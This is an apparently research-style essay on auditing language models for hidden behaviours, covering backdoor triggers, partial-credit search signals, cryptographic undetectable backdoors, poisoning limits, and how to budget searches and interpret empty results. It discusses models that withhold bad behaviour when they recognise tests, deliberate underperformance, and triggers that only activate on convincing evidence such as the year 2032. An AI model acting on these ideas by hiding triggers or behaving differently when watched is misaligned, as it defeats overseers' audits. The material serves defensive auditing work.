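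An auditor cannot count on a backdoor responding to inputs that only resemble its trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is a citation of a technical standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which makes a model label malicious inputs as benign. The researchers expected any technical authority followed by a section number to trigger the backdoor, because that pattern seemed simpler to store than an exact eight-token phrase. They tested 42 prefixes in ten categories and found that the backdoor was narrower. By contrast, the backdoors in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also responded to alternative words. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's size or fine-tuning method and its response to partial triggers, so an auditor has little basis for predicting how exact a match must be.

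### Signals before the first hit

Even when a behaviour is all-or-nothing, something else about the model may change gradually. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained models to give a fixed response only when a prompt contained all of k particular strings, for k from 1 to 10. The training data also paired prompts containing only some of the strings with normal responses, which taught the models to ignore incomplete triggers.

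Kaneko then used PICCOLO, an existing search method, to look for strings that raised the log-probability of the fixed response, and used these strings to choose test prompts. A second model learned from the results to predict which prompts would trigger the backdoor. When the trigger had one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from correct labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The difficulty therefore grew with the number of strings, but far more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Partial triggers probably still raised the log-probability of the fixed response, even though the models had learned not to respond to them.

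Activations can also give partial credit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a reference model to copy a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. These are the differences for three of the models, measured in standard deviations from the average for ordinary prompts:

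| Backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Safeguards fail between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The near misses stand out clearly for the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor, modestly for the Voldemort one and hardly at all for the third. For the first two, an auditor could use the near misses to move towards the trigger before seeing the behaviour.

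Auditors can use such a signal only if they have enough access to the model. Skapars and colleagues recovered some backdoor triggers in fewer than 1,000 search steps, but they had the model's full output logits, which an auditor who sees only text would not have. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a list of promising single tokens and build up candidate triggers one token at a time. This avoids testing the roughly 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of length k, but it works only if the early tokens have a measurable effect on their own.

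### Triggers in ordinary language

A trigger that makes sense in ordinary language leaves fewer possibilities to test. If an auditor lists 10,000 topics and 100 types of user, there are a million combinations, which is few enough to test them all. A model that writes realistic prompts will also tend to cover common topics without anyone listing them.

For the activation-matching experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts without knowing about any of the backdoors. Three groups were related to the Voldemort backdoor, ten to the sexist one and twelve to the one that combines a policy question with a claimed federal position. These counts somewhat overstate what a blind search would find, because the researchers specified a few of the relevant groups. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups, which is plausible for a topic like Harry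 Potter but much less so for a trigger that is an arbitrary string.

Skapars and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that arbitrary strings are harder to recover than ordinary language. When they tried to reconstruct texts containing personal details, their method recovered 2.9 per cent of the ordinary tokens, 0.9 per cent of the tokens in passwords and one of the 1,237 tokens in social security numbers. The position of these details in the text could account for some of the difference.

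### Whether a judge can recognise the behaviour

A search can trigger a behaviour without anyone noticing. A repeated hateful phrase is obvious, but a stray fact about whales or a multiplication instead of an addition is easy to overlook. If the judge overlooks it, the auditor misses the behaviour, and a guided search discards a prompt it should have built on.

Deliberate underperformance is even harder to find, because a single wrong answer could be an honest mistake. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out that nobody can observe a model's true ability directly, so auditors have to use indirect tests, such as asking the same questions in exam-like and casual settings. The judge then has to compare two success rates instead of reading one response.

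Large effects are much easier to find than small ones, even when their triggers are equally rare, because each candidate trigger takes fewer answers to test. Suppose a password raises a model's score from 70 to 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about 290 questions with the password and 290 without it. Testing 1,000 candidate passwords would take about 290,000 answers, even if they all shared one set of answers without a password, and would wrongly flag about 50 of them. If the password raised the score from 25 to 60 per cent, about 30 questions per candidate would be enough.

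### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

GPT-5.2 correctly labelled nearly all the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests. If a model misbehaves only when it takes a prompt to be real, the trigger alone is not enough. The chance of a hit is:

P(hit) = P(trigger present) × P(model takes the prompt to be real, given the trigger)

Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, both in tests and in real use, and the model recognises 99 per cent of the test prompts as tests and withholds the behaviour. An auditor would see the behaviour once per 100,000 prompts on average. If the model never mistook a real conversation for a test, users would encounter the behaviour 100 times as often as the tests suggested.

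A gradient-guided search may add tokens that bring a prompt closer to the trigger but also make it look less like anything a user would write. The prompt is then more likely to contain the trigger, but also easier to recognise as a test. An auditor who sees only the final response can't tell whether a failed prompt lacked the trigger or was recognisable as a test.

### The hash example

Even the best possible search over prompts would fail to find some behaviours. Wu and Hilton also discuss one example, the model from the first section that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole output, so a nearly correct output doesn't help choose the next guess. Finding an input that produces one chosen output would take around 10⁷⁷ guesses.

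The probability of that output is nevertheless easy to estimate, at one in 2²⁵⁶. If a model repeats its input and the inputs are random 256-bit strings, each output is just as rare, but an auditor can produce any of them on the first attempt by typing it.

The estimate for the hash depends on treating the function as random, and it is an average over outputs. If the inputs were only 100 bits long, there would be far too few to produce every output, so most outputs would have a true probability of zero and the rest at least one in 2¹⁰⁰.

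Importance sampling would return zero here because it would never find a hit. ARC is interested in activation extrapolation, the approach behind QLD, partly because it does not need to find a hit.

### What the cryptographic proofs establish

Cryptographers have proved that finding a backdoor can be as hard as recovering the input to a hash. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. They prove two main results about what the company could hide from any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

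The first result applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, nobody without the company's secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even by reading the backdoored classifier's weights. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to conceal the mechanism, so reading the weights might reveal that there is a backdoor without revealing any input that triggers it.

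In the second result, even someone with the weights and the training data cannot tell that the backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Anyone who sees one input that triggers this backdoor can make more, a weakness the first backdoor lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive the further training that networks normally receive.

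Both results are about classifiers. Draguns and colleagues (2024) claim that a language model can contain a backdoor that even a defender with full access to the weights cannot elicit. According to Kaneko, their method writes the backdoor directly into the weights instead of teaching it through training examples.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender who cannot find a trigger could at least recognise it on arrival. They study a game with four steps:

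1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

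The defender needs the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of the original and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. If d is 1,000, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in 1,000. The defender learns a new function from random samples, which are unlikely to include inputs that the backdoor affects, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to recognise in this setting, although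 it is harder to find by sampling.

This defence works with realistic computing power for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a faster defence takes about as long as running the tree once. But no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.

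This negative result also rules out an efficient search for the input that triggers the backdoor in these circuits. The backdoored function in the proof differs from the original on only one input. If an efficient search could find that input, the defender could run the search and compare its result with the input they had received.

### Whether ordinary training would produce such a lock

These proofs show that unfindable triggers can exist, but someone has to build them on purpose. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

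Kaneko gives a stronger argument about backdoors planted by poisoning, where the attacker's secret rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training teaches a model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, the backdoor activated if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggering examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models predicted it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On new lists, both the backdoored models and the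 defender's models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The backdoored models still got 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples right, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

However, a rule that is easy to learn from examples may still be hard to find without them. Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have. A few examples containing "Quartz ledger:" would probably reveal Khilar's backdoor, but the theorem doesn't show how to get them. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain.

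The argument also doesn't cover someone who edits the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor. For such a model, knowing who trained it and how may help more than any amount of searching. The client could demand proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

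Ordinary training could still hide a behaviour, though less perfectly. Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to work out how these networks work. They add that a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to identify a trigger that can't be found from the weights alone.

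### Evidence that auditors cannot fake

Auditors may be unable to reproduce a trigger even when it doesn't involve cryptography. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the toy example of a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until it infers that the year is 2032. An auditor can write "It is 2032" in a prompt, but a capable model may not infer the year from that alone. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not work either, because the model could detect other details that don't fit. When 2032 arrives, convincing evidence will be everywhere, and the hidden behaviour will go from almost never happening to happening all the time without any change to the model.

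Much of the objection about training does not apply to this example. A model could easily learn to recognise the year from news articles, so Kaneko's limit on unlearnable rules would not prevent it. The auditor would find it hard to produce the evidence. Kaneko's theorem also does not cover systems that consult an outside service, and a deployed agent with web access could look up the date.

Hilton suggests that an auditor who doesn't know how to make the evidence convincing could randomise the uncertain details, for instance by generating articles with many different names for the president in 2032. If the model checks three details and each has a one-in-ten chance of looking right, one set of articles in 1,000 will pass, which is common enough to find by sampling. If it checks ten, only one in ten billion will pass. Sampling would then be impractical, but a method for estimating very low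 probabilities might still detect the risk. Hilton hopes such a method could analyse the model's internals to identify the separate checks and work out what the model would do if they all passed, even if nobody knew how to satisfy each one.

The approach works only if the random articles include some that would convince the model. Wu and Hilton propose a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might encounter in deployment. They warn that catastrophe would then need a very demanding definition, because otherwise the model could cause a false alarm by meeting the definition accidentally on a strange input. The estimation methods they tested are also far from able to handle a large model that reasons about the date.

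Still, faking the year is a practical problem, whereas reversing a hash is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for everyone. A model that acts on weak evidence will sometimes be fooled by a test, but if it demands overwhelming evidence, it will also miss some real opportunities to act. An auditor with white-box access might be able to change the model's beliefs directly, much as steering suppressed Claude 4.5's awareness of being tested. Cryptographic locks are therefore mainly a concern for models from untrusted sources. For a model that a developer trained in the ordinary way, the more realistic worry is a trigger that is easy to describe but impossible to stage convincingly. A search over prompts could include the right words thousands of times without ever testing what the model would do if it believed them.

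## Dividing the budget and reading an empty search

No single method finds every kind of hidden behaviour, so an auditor with a fixed budget has to decide which methods to use, in what order, and how much of the budget to give each. The order matters because the results of a simple method can show where a more demanding one should start.

### A working order

In the typical workflow Anthropic describes for its Bloom tool, users specify the behaviour, check by hand whether a few sample evaluations capture it, and only then run large sweeps. Other audits can start the same way, so that auditors can fix a fault in the judge after 200 responses instead of discovering it after paying for a million.

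Random sampling from realistic prompts comes next. It estimates how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use and may turn up behaviours that nobody has named. It also produces near misses, such as responses that score just below the judge's threshold. An auditor testing whether a model advises people to stop taking a prescribed medicine might find no hits but several responses that suggest skipping a dose before a night shift. A guided search can start from those responses.

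The choice of guided method depends on the auditor's access and on whether there is a partial-credit signal, meaning a measurement that changes before the first hit. With black-box access, the practical choice is usually a language model that writes prompts. An auditor with the weights can use gradients if they have a specific output to aim for, or logit amplification if they have an earlier version of the model. If there is no partial-credit signal, the auditor may do better to generate prompts in bulk until one produces a hit.

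The auditor then confirms each hit on the unmodified model, with the settings users will get, by drawing about 100 new responses to the prompt and reading some of them. If a hit came from a steered or amplified model, the auditor first needs to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour in the unmodified model. Finally, the auditor measures how often realistic inputs cause the behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues followed much of this order for WeirdChat, but stopped after measuring the rate for each kind of prompt.

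| Method | Access needed | Cost | Finds best | Misses | Gives a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of prompts | Black-box | About 3/p calls for a 95% chance of a hit | Common failures, including unnamed ones | Very rare failures, arbitrary triggers | Yes |
| Repeated sampling of one prompt | Black-box | About 1/p calls per hit | Rare responses to a risky prompt | Failures on other prompts | Yes, for that prompt |
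| Importance sampling | Output probabilities, plus weights for a steered copy | Often a tenth of direct sampling or less | Rates of rare responses | Failures the proposal seldom produces | Yes |
| Staged sampling | Black-box, with a graded score | Thousands of calls per estimate | Extremes of something measurable, such as length | All-or-nothing behaviours | Yes |
| Prompts written by a language model | Black-box | Thousands of calls or more, plus the helper model | Failures on readable prompts | Arbitrary strings, subjects the writer neglects | No |
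| Prompt writer trained by reinforcement learning | Black-box, sometimes output probabilities | Often 100,000 calls or more | Many hits for one behaviour | Variety, and rare behaviours without a signal | No |
| Gradient-guided search | White-box | Tens of thousands of calls per run | Strings that force a chosen output | Triggers that give no partial credit | No |
| Steering or noise | White-box | Hundreds of calls or more | Behaviours whose trigger is unknown | The trigger itself, subtle behaviours | No |
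| Logit amplification | Logits of two versions | Two model runs per response | Changes made by recent training | Behaviours that both versions share | No |
| Scan for memorised triggers | White-box | Hundreds of samples, plus tests of candidates | Fixed phrases learned in fine-tuning | Triggers that are topics or situations | No |

Here p is the probability of a hit on one call. The importance sampling figure comes from Angell and colleagues and applies only when the proposal distribution is good.

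### Splitting one million calls

People who search for lost ships and aircraft face a similar problem. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, give the standard way to divide the effort. If p(j) is the probability that the object is in place j, and bⱼ(z) is the chance that z hours of searching there would find it, the searchers choose the hours zⱼ to maximise:

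Σ p(j) bⱼ(zⱼ)

The total hours must stay within the budget. In an audit, the places correspond to kinds of hidden behaviour and the hours to model calls. A model can have several kinds at once, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

The formula favours whichever method adds most to the total, even if another finds more hits. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of containing an accidental failure and a 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. If 50,000 more calls would raise the chance of finding an existing failure from 60 to 65 per cent, they add 2.5 percentage points. If the same number of calls would raise the chance of finding an existing backdoor from 10 to 40 per cent, they add 3. The backdoor search is slightly better, and clearly better if a backdoor would do more harm. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

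Consider a company that wants to deploy a chat model from a third party, who fine-tuned it from a well-known public model. The company has the weights of both and a large collection of realistic conversations. It is worried about advice to stop taking prescribed medicine, and about a backdoor. It could divide a million calls like this:

| Task | Calls | How the company uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20,000 | Testing and repairing the judge |
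| Random sampling | 400,000 | One response to each of 400,000 conversations |
| Prompts written by a language model | 150,000 | Five separate runs of 30,000 |
| Amplification and steering | 80,000 | 30,000 amplified responses at two calls each, and 20,000 calls for steering |
| Gradient-guided search | 100,000 | Two runs of 25,000 on each model |
| Confirming hits | 100,000 | 50 kinds of prompt, with 20 rewordings of each and 100 responses to each rewording |
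| Measuring rates | 50,000 | Responses to realistic prompts of the kinds that failed |
| Reserve | 100,000 | Methods that are still finding new failures |

Xun and colleagues count generating a response, scoring a response and computing a gradient as one call each, and found this accurate to within a factor of two for their methods. The same convention works here, with the judge's computation and the time people spend reading added separately.

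Random sampling gets the largest share because no other task covers ordinary use so broadly. If it finds nothing, the 3/n upper bound on the rate is 7.5 in a million. Another 400,000 calls would only halve that bound and use most of the money for everything else. Prompt-writing is split into separate runs because a single run can settle on one subject. The gradient-guided runs start only after amplification or steering suggests an output to aim for. Half of them use the original public model as a control.

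In one hypothetical case, the random sample contains no confirmed hits, but the prompt writer starts from the near misses and finds that the model sometimes tells people who mention an upcoming night shift to stop taking a medicine that makes them drowsy. A classifier then searches 400,000 unused conversations, without calling the target, and picks out 40 of this kind, or one in 10,000. The company draws 1,000 responses to each, and 1,600 of the 40,000 are hits. The failure rate is therefore about 4 per cent of responses in these conversations and about four per million responses overall.

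This is consistent with the empty random sample, because at this rate a sample of that size would contain 1.6 such hits on average and none about 20 per cent of the time. Since the estimate rests on only 40 conversations, the company would learn more by finding other such conversations than by drawing more responses to the same 40. The estimate also covers only this failure, and the limit of 7.5 in a million still applies to all failures of this type together.

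### Moving budget when a method stalls

The company should write down a rule for when to stop using a method before the audit starts. One workable rule is to divide each guided method's share of the calls into five blocks. After each block, the auditor counts the new kinds of confirmed failure and checks whether the best partial-credit score has risen. If two blocks in a row produce neither a new kind nor a higher score, the auditor stops the method. Its remaining calls go to whichever method is finding the most new kinds per call, or to random sampling if every guided method has stalled. The auditor doesn't reallocate the calls set aside for confirming hits and measuring rates.

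Counting kinds of failure prevents a search from keeping its budget by finding the same failure hundreds of times. The reason for stopping after repeated failure comes from older work on software testing. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, let θ(i) be the probability that one application of a method misses fault i. If E is the average over faults, two applications both miss a random fault with probability:

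E[θ²] ≥ (E[θ])²

The two sides are equal only if every fault is equally hard to find. If a method misses half of all faults 10 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent of the time, one run misses 50 per cent of faults on average. Two runs both miss 41 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected if their misses were independent. A fault that survives the first run is probably one of the hard ones, and the second run misses it 82 per cent of the time.

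The rule penalises methods that start slowly. Fine-tuning on real hits is one such method, but the budget of an audit this size is too small for it anyway. A prompt writer trained by reinforcement learning may need an agreed training period before its first check.

### Comparing methods fairly

Deciding how to divide the budget between methods requires a fair comparison, because gains from extra attempts can easily be mistaken for gains from a better method. *BLOOM-WILT* used the same 100 scenarios and the same judge in all its tests. On one behaviour, the plain auditor averaged 23.5 per cent on the judge's scale with one conversation per scenario, and 51.0 per cent when it could hold several and keep the highest-scoring one. A version that revised its approach between conversations reached 66.2 per cent. Revision seems to add about 43 points compared with a single attempt, but only about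 15 at equal compute.

Beyer and colleagues found that, at equal compute, combining prompt optimisation with repeated sampling of responses worked better than prompt optimisation alone.

Keeping the highest-scoring conversation also favours conversations that the judge overrates. A second judge that guided none of the searches should therefore score the final results. Each method needs a similar amount of tuning, since tuning can make a large difference. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning team's version of GCG did far better than the standard one. *BLOOM-WILT* tuned every method on 15 scenarios outside the test.

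Results from a single run can mislead. A method that finds 0, 0 and 30 hits in three runs has the same average as one that finds 10 each time, but an auditor who can do only one run should prefer the second. Xun and colleagues ran each method three times per task and gave failed runs a poor score instead of leaving them out.

A comparison of search methods should report the variety of hits as well as their number. If one method returns 300 hits that all expose the same failure and another returns 40 that expose twelve different failures, the first is more useful for collecting training examples and the second for learning what is wrong with the model. The comparison should also report how probable the hits are under the unmodified model.

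### What an empty search justifies

The company may finish the audit without finding a backdoor. The 3/n bound doesn't settle whether one exists, because a trigger phrase might never appear in ordinary conversations. That depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand and how often the search finds one that is there. If these are p and d, and the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

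P(backdoor | nothing found) = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

If the prior probability of a backdoor is 10 per cent, 100 out of 1,000 models would contain one. A method that finds 60 per cent of planted backdoors would find 60 of these and miss 40. It would find nothing in 940 models, including those 40, so the probability that a model contains a backdoor after an empty search is 40/940, or about 4.3 per cent.

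The search has cut the probability of a backdoor by more than half, which is useful but far from enough to rule one out. It also changes which kind of backdoor is more likely. Suppose that 50 of the 100 backdoors respond to a fixed phrase and 50 to a situation, and the method finds 90 per cent of the phrase backdoors and 30 per cent of the situation backdoors. It still finds 60 in total, but 35 of the 40 it misses respond to a situation. The company should then use its next calls on a method suited to situation backdoors.

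The 60 per cent comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and it may not apply to this model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits in small models by several training methods and matched how strongly the models showed them. Activation oracles, one of the white-box tools in AuditBench, identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained fresh models on the first models' responses, the rate fell to 16.3 per cent. A fall of the same proportion would take the company's method from 60 to 24 per cent and leave the probability of a backdoor at 7.8 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the study used models with about a billion parameters and tested white-box tools, not searches over prompts. But success rates in AuditBench also varied greatly with how the behaviour had been planted.

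Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports clear traces of the training in 33 models with planted behaviours and up to 32 billion parameters. It argues that these traces are stronger than realistic training would leave.

The 60 per cent figure could also be too low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. They retrained 80 planted models by a gentler method, and the models that recovered most of their general ability were also those where the logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule. A tool tested on damaged models could therefore do better on a real one. The company should test the method on models whose behaviours were planted in several ways and report the range of results.

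More searching helps only if it can find what the first search missed. If each run has an independent 60 per cent chance of finding any given backdoor, a second empty run lowers the probability that the model has one from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent. If every run finds the same 60 per cent of backdoors, the probability stays at 4.3 per cent even after a hundred more empty runs. Most methods probably fall between these two cases.

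The same applies to two different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are their chances of missing each backdoor, Littlewood and colleagues show that both miss a random one with probability:

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the methods tend to miss the same backdoors. It is negative when each is good at finding the backdoors the other misses, and the pair then does better than two independent methods. If each method finds 60 per cent of backdoors, the remaining probability could be anywhere from zero to 4.3 per cent. An auditor can estimate where it falls in that range by running both methods on the same models with planted backdoors and counting the backdoors that both miss.

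Methods that look very different can still share a weakness. A gradient-guided search and a language model that writes prompts will both miss a backdoor that stays inactive whenever the model detects a test. Both will also discard a real hit if they use the same faulty judge.

A shared weakness of this kind delayed the search for the Air France aircraft that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ships listened along its expected route for its two beacons. Stone and colleagues later estimated that a single beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash, and that ships had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working one nearby. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 72 per cent. Stone and colleagues settled on 77 per cent, which made the area the ships had covered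 look much less likely to contain the wreck. The wreck was there, and probably neither beacon had worked. Stone and colleagues had also drawn a second map, which assumed both beacons had failed and gave the right area a high probability. An auditor can likewise repeat the calculation without the assumption they trust least, such as that the model never noticed the tests.

### What an audit report should state

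General standards for audit reports already exist. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to reach similar conclusions. They also recommend fixing the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For a search for hidden behaviour, readers also need to know:

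- which version of the model the auditor tested, with what system prompt, tools and temperature, and how this differs from the deployed product;
- the definition of the target behaviour, the judge's instructions, and its error rates on labelled responses that nobody used to improve it;
- where the prompts came from and which kinds of real use they leave out;
- what access the auditor had, and what the developer refused;
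- the calls, total computation and human hours spent on each method, including failed runs and any budget that moved;
- how many hits the auditor confirmed on the unmodified model, how many kinds of failure they represent, and how often each occurs under realistic inputs;
- for an empty search, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate, the share of planted behaviours that each method found, how researchers planted them, and which ones every method missed;
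- the prior behind any stated probability that a backdoor exists;
- which changes to the model or its use would make the findings out of date.

If the company reported only that it had found no backdoor, nobody else could reproduce the 4.3 per cent figure or recalculate it under their own assumptions.

Some of this information, especially prompts that reliably produce dangerous responses, could help people misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The public version can leave out working prompts and still give the counts, costs and error rates.
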